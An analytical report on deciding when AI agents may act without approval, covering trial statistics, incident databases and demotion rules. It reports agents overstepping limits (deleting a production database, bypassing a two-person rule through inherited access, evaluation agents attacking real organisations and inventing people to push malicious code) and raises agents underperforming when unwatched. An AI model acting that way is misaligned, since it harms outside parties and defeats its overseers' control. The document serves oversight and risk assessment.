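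Windows of 50 are far too small for this decision. Two corrections in 50 are compatible with a true correction rate of about 12%, more than double the ceiling. The apparent improvement may also be luck, because an agent with a constant 4% rate will do better in a later window than in an earlier one about 40% of the time.

The second fault of the improvement condition is that it excludes any agent that has never needed a correction, because its correction rate can't fall any lower. The shop would have to pass over that agent while promoting one that began badly and improved. Dropping the improvement condition and requiring the correction rate to stay under the ceiling over a larger sample would fix both faults.

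Tired reviewers can also produce the low correction rate that the rule requires. If refund reviewers' detection rate fell over a long session as steeply as that of Anthropic's testers, the correction rate would fall by about 70% even if the agent's error rate never changed. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend regular planted checks. Their small pilot measured how different techniques affected the quality of the agent's answers, but didn't test the promotion rule.

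*Scan the Skill*, by the same two researchers, who work at a company that makes software for controlling agents, sets thresholds in a more defensible way. The organisation states the failure rate it will accept for a class of actions, and the zero-failure formula gives the number of consecutive clean approvals required. Writing documentation, with an accepted failure rate of 10%, requires 29 approvals. Ordinary shell commands, at 5%, require 59, and changes to business logic, at 2%, require 149. Deployments, repository deletions and similar actions never qualify, however long the clean record, because they are irreversible.

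Khan and K S, who work at Intel, suggest a different kind of evidence for coding agents. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, ask whether anything independent of the agent's own report shows that the work is finished. Their gates become stricter as autonomy rises:

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A record that separates successful edits from attempted ones, and a report of how much work nobody checked |
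| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a flag that there was none; no leaked credentials in the record |
| L3 | Run several sessions and helper agents that build on each other | The exact origin of every file passed between sessions; checks behind at least 95% of completion claims |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within set policies | Signed records of origin, tasks that pass independent tests, and a log that others can replay |

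The 95% target is far from current practice, at least in Khan and K S's data. In 45 sessions from one developer, the agent marked 322 tasks as complete after editing code, and only 136 of those (42.2%) had a check between the edit and the claim.

These gates depend less on a reviewer's attention than the apprentice rule does, but the prototype records only that a check ran, not whether it passed. An agent that ran a failing test before every claim of completion would score 100%. Khan and K S put fixing this first on their list of improvements. Even a passing test covers only what somebody thought to test, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a passing result can speed up approval when the real risk lies elsewhere.

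The gates also need a sample size, because if 95 of 100 claims are backed by a check, the true share could be as low as 90%. The software that decides what counts as a check also makes mistakes. In a blind audit, it was right about 25 of 30 episodes it had labelled unverified and 29 of 30 it had labelled verified.

### What a supervised trial leaves out

Even a large trial with attentive reviewers measures how the agent performs under supervision, which the step-up removes. Taneja and Weber point out that if reviewers reject the bad actions, a clean record of approved actions is partly evidence about the reviewers. The shop can avoid this problem by counting every wrong refund the agent prepares, including those that employees stop.

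Better counting can't correct for other differences. Once customers discover that nobody looks at refunds below $50, some will send false claims for $49. The trial contained no such claims because they would have been pointless. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell that nobody is checking. Astra could underperform unnoticed when told to, which makes this possibility hard to dismiss but doesn't show that a refund agent would do the same. The most direct evidence would come from letting the agent pay a random half of the small refunds without approval and auditing them afterwards. At 750 a week, the shop would have 3,000 audited cases in four weeks.

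A clean trial is also weak evidence against rare, severe harm. Suppose that once in 100,000 refunds the agent goes wrong and uses up its entire $10,000 daily limit. A six-week trial has only an 11% chance of including such an event. Yet at 78,000 refunds a year, these events would cost about $7,800 a year on average, compared with $600 for small errors at the trial's upper limit. The daily limit does more to control this risk than any trial the shop could practically run.

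For harm that takes several steps, the amount of testing needed also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start it ten times at each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. They want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. This record is enough for a deployment of up to 169 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Giving an agent a longer memory or saved work could therefore weaken the evidence from earlier tests, even if the agent got no better at any single step. The analysis also assumes that the agent does no better in deployment than it did from the testers' prepared starting points,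 which the tests themselves can't confirm.

A clean trial proves less about kinds of task that were rare in it. For example, a trial in February and March contains few Christmas gift returns. If 200 of the 12,000 refunds were gift returns and all were correct, the limit on the error rate for gift returns alone is 1.5%, or 60 times the overall figure. The agent may still handle gift returns perfectly well.

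Checking the data repeatedly can unintentionally weaken a statistical test. Under the rule in *Scan the Skill*, a rejection resets the count to zero. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time, the rate that 59 clean approvals should rule out, has about a 5% chance of passing on any run of 59. But because it can keep trying, it will eventually pass. This takes an average of 392 approvals, which Taneja and Weber present as the effort needed to earn autonomy. An organisation could restore the intended protection by limiting the number of attempts and requiring a longer clean run in each. With five attempts, a run of 90 clean approvals would keep the overall chance of wrongly passing below 5%.

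A company with many agents faces the same issue. Taneja and Weber calculate that an organisation running 100 separate trials at 95% confidence should expect about five wrong promotions. That is the worst case, in which every agent is exactly at the tolerance, but a company that promotes hundreds of agents should use a stricter confidence level.

Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results is another form of repeated looking. The shop might examine its trial at $50, $75 and $100 and pick the highest limit that happened to have no errors below it. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates AI agents for deployment in organisations, avoids this by choosing its thresholds on one set of cases, then testing them unchanged on 375 others. The shop could choose its limit using results from the first three weeks and test it on the last three.

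The supplier may also replace the model during the trial. If a new model arrives after week four, only the last two weeks, or 4,000 refunds, are evidence about the agent that the shop will deploy, and they give a limit of about 1 in 1,300. Pooling all six weeks assumes that the new model is at least as reliable as the old one, which is what the shop needs to find out. The shop can recover some of the lost evidence by running the first 8,000 requests through the new model and examining the cases where the two models disagree. If they differ on 60 refunds, an employee can check them all in an afternoon. This would miss errors that both models make, but it would reveal most of what the upgrade changed.

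### Driverless cars, the longest record

Driverless cars have far more recorded use than office agents, and the harm they cause is easier to count. They also went through the same kind of increase in autonomy when companies removed the safety driver, who sat in the car ready to take over.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars do no worse takes 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

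Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet added about 50 million miles in a quarter.

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58). Even allowing for sampling error, the true rate is at most about a seventh of the human one. Deaths are much harder to judge. Even if none of the three crashes had been fatal, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used, so the largest record available is still slightly too short for their test after ten years.

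Zeros in individual cities need the same caution as a clean refund trial. Waymo lists a reduction of 100% in serious crashes for three of its cities, but the evidence behind that figure varies enormously:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
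| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

A fleet that was exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of reaching "100% fewer" in Atlanta.

Waymo produced these comparisons itself, and they depend on adjustments. It raises the human rate for injury crashes because drivers don't report all of them, and it reweights the human data toward the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, found similar results for injuries, though it isn't fully independent because it uses Waymo's mileage and companies' crash reports. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, close to the 82% in Waymo's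 own data. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Other companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and they don't publish it. Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in the data, which could be an excellent record or a terrible one depending on how many miles it drove.

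Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, long before it had driven enough miles to draw any conclusion about deaths. The company evaluates readiness through a separate safety case, an argument that combines many kinds of evidence. The 271.3 million miles came after the launch, so they could only show afterward whether the decision was right. They also cover several years of changing software, and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. A new software version or a move to freeways therefore needs its own evidence.

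### Claims that no trial can reach

Some systems need to be more reliable than a trial period can demonstrate. In a 1993 paper, the software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined requirements such as no more than one failure in a billion hours, a standard used for critical aircraft software. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than 340 years, and engineers couldn't change the software during that time.

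Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a clean record, without other evidence, is a weak basis for predicting future failures. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after n clean trials, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. After 12,000 clean refunds, the shop has roughly even odds of getting through the next 12,000 without an error. Those odds are acceptable for $30 refunds, but if a single failure would be a disaster, a trial as long as the planned deployment would still leave about a 50% chance of one.

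No assessor starts out knowing nothing about the system. Engineers know how they built it, and they may have tested it heavily or used a similar one for years. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference to combine such knowledge with a record of clean operation. Few people could honestly state a belief about every possible failure rate, so an assessor needs to state only one, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000". The calculation then uses the least favourable pattern of beliefs that fits this statement.

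Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that its agent's error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The least favourable pattern puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a faulty agent would be hardest to detect. After n clean refunds, confidence in the claim is at least:

0.9 × 0.9999^n ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% confidence after 830 clean refunds, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. But if the shop begins with only 50% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, it needs about 3,270 clean refunds, so prior evidence reduces the testing needed only when it is strong.

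The argument therefore depends mostly on where the 90% came from. The shop could reasonably base it on a careful replay of several thousand old refunds with known correct amounts, but not on the supplier's assurances or a good impression from the first week. If that week is also part of the trial, the shop would be counting it twice. The method also doesn't help with inattentive reviewers. The 830 refunds have to be known to be correct, so if employees notice only 13.6% of errors, the shop needs about 6,100 approvals to get the same evidence.

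## What incident records can and cannot show

A trial of a few weeks will probably not include the accident that would worry a company most, so reviewers also study accidents at other organisations. Public databases list thousands of incidents involving AI. They show how things go wrong, but they are not evidence of how often they do.

### Five facts about an incident

A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in about nine seconds. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes before release. It used an access token issued for managing domain names. The token also allowed its user to delete production data, and the agent used it to delete the database and its backups.

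A reviewer who wants to use this case in a step-up decision needs five facts about it:

| Question | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| How autonomous was the agent at that moment? | It deleted the data without waiting for approval |
| What authority did it have? | A token for domain names that could also delete production data |
| Which safeguard failed? | Nobody could react in nine seconds, and the same token reached the backups |
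| What harm occurred? | The loss of the database and its backups |
| How much use lay behind it? | Unknown |

The most useful lesson here for the refund shop is that it should find out what else its agent's login can do in the payment system, whether or not it goes ahead with the step-up.

The third question often needs more than a yes or no. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon required two people to approve production changes, but the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule. A record saying that Amazon required human approval would be accurate but misleading. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a scheme for controlling company agents, has a separate code for cases where human oversight existed but lacked the capacity or authority to act. But it allows only one primary code per incident,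 and PocketOS had at least two weaknesses, the token and the backups.

The fourth question is whether harm occurred or was only shown to be possible. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but there was no documented case of a customer losing data this way. A month later, an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies the Copilot case as demonstrated and the Replit case as realised.

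### The Agent Incident Registry

The Registry contains 487 public records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Its main population is the 336 in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Kumar and colleagues sort these by the highest level of independent action the agent showed in the event, regardless of how its supplier marketed it. They also record how each case came to light. Some were real attacks or attempts, and others were safety failures, in which something went wrong without an attacker. The rest came from researchers who reported a flaw in a product or demonstrated an attack.

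| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records with realised harm | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Records of real attacks or safety failures | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 52 of 169 (31%) | 33 of 59 (56%) |
| Realised harm among those | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Realised harm among researchers' reports and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

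The first two rows are almost identical because real attacks and safety failures nearly always involve harm, while researchers' findings almost never do. The share of records with harm at each autonomy level therefore mostly reflects how many came from researchers, which was 76 of 83 for assistants and 26 of 59 for fully autonomous systems. This makes the first row weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than it appears.

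Kumar and colleagues remove this difference with direct standardisation. For each autonomy level, they calculate the share of records with harm within each of the four types of disclosure (attacks, safety failures, reported flaws and demonstrations). They then average the four shares using the same weights for every level, so that each level has the same mix of types.

The adjusted figures, from assistants to fully autonomous systems, are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The trend across autonomy levels nearly disappears, but these figures also come from a different population, the full catalogue of 487 records. The full catalogue adds robots and vehicles without generative AI (43 of those 44 records involve harm), cases where the AI was the target, and cases where a person acted on the AI's output. Overall, 38% of its records involve harm, compared with 24% in the main population. Comparing the unadjusted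 54% with the adjusted 45% therefore mixes the effect of the adjustment with the effect of adding these records.

The published counts are detailed enough to repeat the adjustment within the main population. Its 336 records consist of 56 attacks or attempts, 38 safety failures, 164 reported flaws and 78 demonstrations. Assistants did harm in 2 of 3, 4 of 4, 1 of 57 and 0 of 19 of these, so their adjusted share is:

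(56 × 2/3 + 38 × 4/4 + 164 × 1/57 + 78 × 0/19) ÷ 336 = 23%

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main population, unadjusted | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Main population, adjusted | 23% | 28% | 22% | 32% |
| Full catalogue, adjusted | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

Most of the slope disappears here too, and what remains depends on a handful of records. The approval-gated group has one real attack and one safety failure. If the attack had done no harm, the group's adjusted share would fall from 28% to 11%. Two records in which researchers' work affected real people or organisations account for six of the ten points between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems. The Registry has the fewest cases for the step from approval to acting alone, which is the step companies most often want to know about.

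The flat adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless, because the adjustment can remove a real effect of autonomy together with the bias. Suppose that fully autonomous agents began to cause twice as many accidents. The Registry would contain more safety failures, and nearly all of them would involve harm, as they do now. The share of safety failures with harm would barely change, and so the adjusted figure would barely change either. Kumar and colleagues say that the adjustment isn't causal and that an effect of autonomy can't be identified from the Registry in either direction.

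### Who reports, and out of how many

A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main population, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The same agents would therefore look more dangerous if a few prolific researchers had published less.

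*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings of the listed companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). For half of the incidents, the company never disclosed even the general type of risk, before or after the incident. The study excludes private firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

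Even a complete list of accidents would not give accident rates, because it would leave out how much each type of system was used. The main population has 7 harmful records for assistants and 32 for fully autonomous systems. If assistants had run a billion sessions and autonomous systems 100 million, autonomous systems would have about 46 times as many recorded harms per session. If the session counts were reversed, assistants would have about twice as many. The Registry cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

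Most of the other facts that a reviewer needs are also missing. The sources don't establish which tools the agent could use in any of the 487 records, or whether a control worked in 390 of them. They contain too little about authority, reversibility and financial loss for Kumar and colleagues to analyse any of them. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them while able to see the first person's answers, so the Registry has no measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

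### Two larger studies

Wang and colleagues instead ask how the form of a failure changes when an agent does more by itself. They searched two public databases with 3,754 records and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system failed the people using or encountering it. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, such as limited visibility and errors that nobody detects. They coded autonomy as low if the user was involved in each action and high if the system took the lead. Two researchers coded a fifth of the incidents independently and agreed very closely on autonomy (kappa 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

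They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high, and found all 12 kinds of failure at both levels. The problem at low autonomy was usually something the system had said, which a person could still question, while at high autonomy it was more often something the system had already done. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no time to stop it, 54 were at high autonomy. By contrast, only 5 of the 54 incidents involving emotional or mental dependence on the system were at high autonomy.

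Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the size of these counts, because the databases contain only failures that became public. The larger number of low-autonomy incidents may mean only that more people use chatbots than agents. The incidents date back to 2016, but most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer technology. Every case in the collection is a failure, so the collection can't show what share of events did harm.

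The search also missed some cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out, 23 qualified. At that rate, it missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all those that belonged in the study. All 23 fit the existing 12 kinds of failure, so that list is more trustworthy than the counts.

Wang and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they write that lowering autonomy changes which form of failure a deployment produces "rather than whether it produces one". Every kind of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, so low autonomy doesn't rule any of them out. But this doesn't show that failures are equally common at both levels. A company could halve its accidents by keeping an approval step and still fit the finding.

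Allmendinger and colleagues also record human involvement, using four levels from the OECD. A language model applied the labels, and people checked a sample of them. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person acts and uses the AI as a tool. At the second, a person approves each of the system's decisions. At the third, a person monitors the system and can stop it. At the highest, the system's actions take effect without anyone reviewing them or being able to stop them. The main results are about company filings and don't compare harm across the four levels.

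Combining the three collections to get a larger sample would be a mistake, because their levels mean different things. Under their published rules, the same event would probably get these labels:

| Event | Kumar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives its user harmful advice | Assistant, the lowest level | Low | No human in the loop, the highest level |
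| An agent plans a task and a person approves its proposal | Approval-gated, the second lowest | High | Human in the loop, the second lowest |
| A coding agent runs commands alone on a task it was given | Semi-autonomous | High | One of the two highest levels |

The chatbot is at opposite ends of two of the scales. The OECD levels depend on who, other than the person harmed, stood between the system's action and the harm. Wang and colleagues could code the refund agent as "high" both before and after its step-up, because their high level includes agents that propose actions for approval. Their data would then provide no information about that step. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that analysis across many incidents needs a common taxonomy and reporting system, but investigators can reconstruct the causes of a single incident without them.

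The collections are more useful for finding gaps in a test plan. Kumar and colleagues compared the Registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent tests that all involve prompt injection by an attacker. But the Registry has 92 safety failures with no attacker, and 87 of them did harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database while trying to help. The refund shop could check its own tests in the same way. If they all involve dishonest customers, it should add some in which an honest customer writes a confusing message.

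### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 for which all five facts are available. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents tried to solve cyber security challenges on simulated networks. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

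| Question | What AISI reports |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agents worked alone over many steps |
| Authority | Open internet access, which AISI had granted on purpose |
| Safeguards | The developers' cyber filters were off; AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm only after the event |
| Realised harm | None found |
| Exposure | 122 runs, of which 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |

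Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, but given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 4.5% and 14%. Knowing the number of runs also lets readers compare models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, though by the formula used for clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 6.6%.

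These ranges are too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

The 8.2% also applies only to this exercise. Besides turning off the filters, AISI had misconfigured the task in some runs, so that it wrongly appeared impossible to complete within the rules. Nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the technical report names five possible contributing factors, and 122 runs can't show how much each one mattered. A company that uses the public version of either model has no reason to expect misconduct in 8% of its sessions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

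The number of runs was useful partly because AISI examined all of them. Its staff had found one case through the alarm, and the review, which combined automated scanning with expert reading, brought the total to ten. An organisation that counted only the cases that set off alarms would have reported 1 in 122 instead of 10 in 122.

### Incidents at the AI laboratories

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, earlier the same month, involved far more agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

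At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. If the probing had no consequences for anyone, it would not count as realised harm under the Registry's rule.

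Even counting these cases is difficult. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of 18 incidents from this period, defines an incident as one departure from a norm by one agent or one coordinated group, so 700 agents attacking Hugging Face together count as a single incident. Dividing 700 by 1,200 would give a "failure rate" of 58%, but the agents were influencing each other, so that figure is a poor guide to what one agent would do alone.

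The study also includes only incidents with an accessible primary source, such as a developer's own disclosure. That is a sensible standard of evidence, but developers that investigate their accidents and publish them will appear in the record more often than those that don't, so a developer's absence isn't evidence that its agents behaved well.

The Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened during evaluations, not while customers were using a released product. A rating that covers only the released product, with its filters and access limits, would have missed them. AISI similarly concludes that harm can come from agents in internal research or with privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in.

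Ordinary companies can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. PocketOS lost its production database during a staging task. If the refund shop tests new versions of its agent with the live payment login, it should rate those tests too, even if it has carefully rated the finished agent.

### What one severe incident can refute

One incident is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, partly because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. After July, no evaluator could reasonably assume that they don't. The Hugging Face break-in refuted the belief that the agents involved were isolated, and Kiro's outage showed that a two-person rule can fail when an agent inherits someone's access. A reviewer whose rating depends on a similar claim should reconsider it after a single case.

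An incident can also count against a claimed failure rate if we know how many chances the system had to fail. Suppose a supplier says that its refund agent uses up the shop's whole $10,000 daily limit by mistake less than once in a million refunds. If this happens within the shop's first 12,000 refunds, either the supplier is wrong or the shop was unlucky, since the chance was at most about 1 in 80. If the shop only hears that it happened to another customer, it can't do this calculation without knowing how many refunds the agent has handled for all customers. With enough customers, the failure would happen occasionally even at a rate of one in a million.

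One incident is a very poor basis for estimating a rate, even when the exposure is known. Suppose the company whose coding agents run 5 million commands a year has one production database wiped during the year. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anything from about one wipe in 40 years to between five and six a year. If each wipe costs $500,000, the expected loss is between $13,000 and $2.8 million a year. If the company did the calculation only because of the accident, the estimate will also tend to be too high, because the company would not have made one after a year without accidents.

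An incident also does not show that autonomy caused the harm, even if the agent was acting alone at the time. A less autonomous setup might have allowed the same harm. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command they were shown, so a person asked to approve the deletion of a database might well have agreed.

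## Granting, limiting and withdrawing autonomy

After a company has weighed its own trial and other organisations' accidents, it has to decide what the agent may do alone. It should decide at the same time how it would withdraw that autonomy, because after an accident the manager who granted it has a reason to make excuses for the agent.

### Writing the decision down

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser designed a form for such decisions, the Security Autonomy Matrix, and summarised it for SANS, an organisation that trains security staff. The matrix is a table with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to undo. Zeltser sorts actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and sets an autonomy level for each class. An agent that removes phishing emails might read every mailbox on its own but need approval for each deletion.

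Zeltser's levels are Manual (a person does everything), Advisory (the agent recommends), Supervised (it acts after approval), Conditional (it acts within limits and people handle exceptions) and Independent (people audit afterwards). The refund agent would move from Supervised to Conditional for small refunds. He calls this the biggest jump in authority, because Conditional is the first level at which an agent can act without a person approving each action.

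Suppose that the shop's six-week trial was clean and that employees caught 40 of 50 planted errors. The completed record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Action class | Spend: paying refunds below $50. Refusals and larger refunds still need approval |
| Autonomy level | Conditional (previously Supervised) |
| Limits | $50 per refund, $100 per customer per month, $10,000 per day |
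| Evidence | 9,000 small refunds with no error found; 40 of 50 planted errors caught; one model version throughout |
| Accountable person | The head of customer service, by name and title |
| Who can step in | The shift manager, who can switch the agent off |
| Remaining harm | Up to about 33 wrong payments a year, costing $1,000; up to $10,000 in a day if the agent goes badly wrong |
| Immediate return to approval | Two wrong payments in a quarter's audits, or the daily limit reached |
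| Events that reopen the decision | A new model, tool or permission; new refund rules; a relevant accident elsewhere |
| Expiry | After six months, approval returns unless the accountable person renews the grant |

The figure of 33 comes from applying the trial's upper limit on the error rate to about 78,000 small refunds a year. That limit was 1 in 3,000, raised to 1 in 2,400 to account for errors that employees miss. The head of customer service can accept or refuse a specific number more easily than a rating of "low residual risk".

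A company can sometimes make an action reversible instead of requiring approval for it or accepting the risk. Zeltser's example is an email agent that moves suspicious messages into a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them. The shop could similarly hold each small refund for a day, which would give it time to cancel a bad batch but make every customer wait.

Singapore launched an official framework on the same subject in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, and that the framework also covers agents from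 outside suppliers. A shop in Singapore therefore shouldn't enter its supplier as the accountable person.

Singapore updated the framework in May. According to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, the new version recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, rolling them out gradually, and having a way to take them offline. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the update covers automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. This advice fits the record well, but the company must choose its own limits and dates.

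### Who gets the new level first

The shop could start with people who have been customers for five years, since they are unlikely to cheat it. That would keep early losses small, but the shop would learn nothing about people who open new accounts to claim false refunds. Starting with a random tenth of small refunds, about 150 a week, would include both groups. Fraud may still not appear until most small refunds go unchecked and word gets around, so finding none in the first tenth wouldn't show that it's safe to stop checking the last tenth.

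Many companies release agents first to their own staff, who can report problems and tolerate flaws. This isn't always cautious, because an internal agent may be able to reach systems that a customer's agent can't. OpenAI had this problem with an internal model described below.

### Why demotion can be automatic

In the record above, a person must approve the promotion, but demotion is automatic because wrongly demoting an agent does much less harm than wrongly leaving it running. If the shop demotes a sound agent, employees spend about 70 minutes a day approving small refunds until someone corrects the mistake. A faulty agent left running overnight could lose the shop $10,000.

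Automatic demotion can happen even when the agent has done nothing wrong. The agent pays out about $6,400 on an average day, so a busy day after Christmas could reach the $10,000 limit. If this happens often, the manager will probably raise the limit or ignore the alarm. A dishonest customer might also work out how to trigger a demotion.

Claude Code has an automatic rule of this kind. If the check in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to manual approval, as Anthropic explained when it changed the default in August. The company had earlier reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At that rate, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so the rule should rarely interrupt ordinary work unless false alarms cluster.

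But the rule passes a suspicious session to the user, who may be a weaker safeguard. In Anthropic's own study, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%. A user who has just seen three blocked actions may read the next prompt much more carefully than the people in the study, who had no warning. Demotion makes a system safer only if human review works at the lower level. After five months without approving a small refund, the shop's employees may be out of practice. The shop could keep sending them a random 5% of small refunds, about 75 a week, and plant an occasional error among them.

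### Choosing the threshold

Zeltser's example threshold for demoting the phishing agent is two legitimate messages removed in a quarter. The refund shop can't simply copy this threshold, because its agent pays about 19,500 small refunds a quarter. Even an excellent agent, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, would make about two mistakes a quarter. If the shop noticed every mistake, the agent would lose its autonomy in 58% of quarters under that threshold.

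The threshold therefore has to be tied to a known amount of checking. Suppose an employee audits 200 randomly chosen small refunds a week, or 2,600 a quarter, and finds every error among them. If the audits find two errors in a quarter, the agent goes back to needing approval.

| True error rate | Errors expected in the audit | Chance of demotion in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 3% |
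| 1 in 2,400 (the trial's upper limit) | 1.1 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 1 in 500 | 5.2 | 97% |

An agent with the highest error rate the shop accepted would still lose its autonomy in 29% of quarters. Waiting for a third error would cut this to 10%, but an agent that gets 1 in 500 refunds wrong would then keep its autonomy in about one in nine quarters. The better threshold depends on how bad the shop thinks it is to withdraw autonomy from an acceptable agent, compared with leaving it with one that makes too many errors.

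At two minutes per refund, this audit takes nearly seven hours a week, most of the about eight hours that the step-up saves. The shop could reduce the sample to 50 a week after a good first quarter. A threshold of two errors would then still catch an agent that fails once in 100 refunds, but would have only a 37% chance of catching one that fails once in 500.

### The cost of holding back

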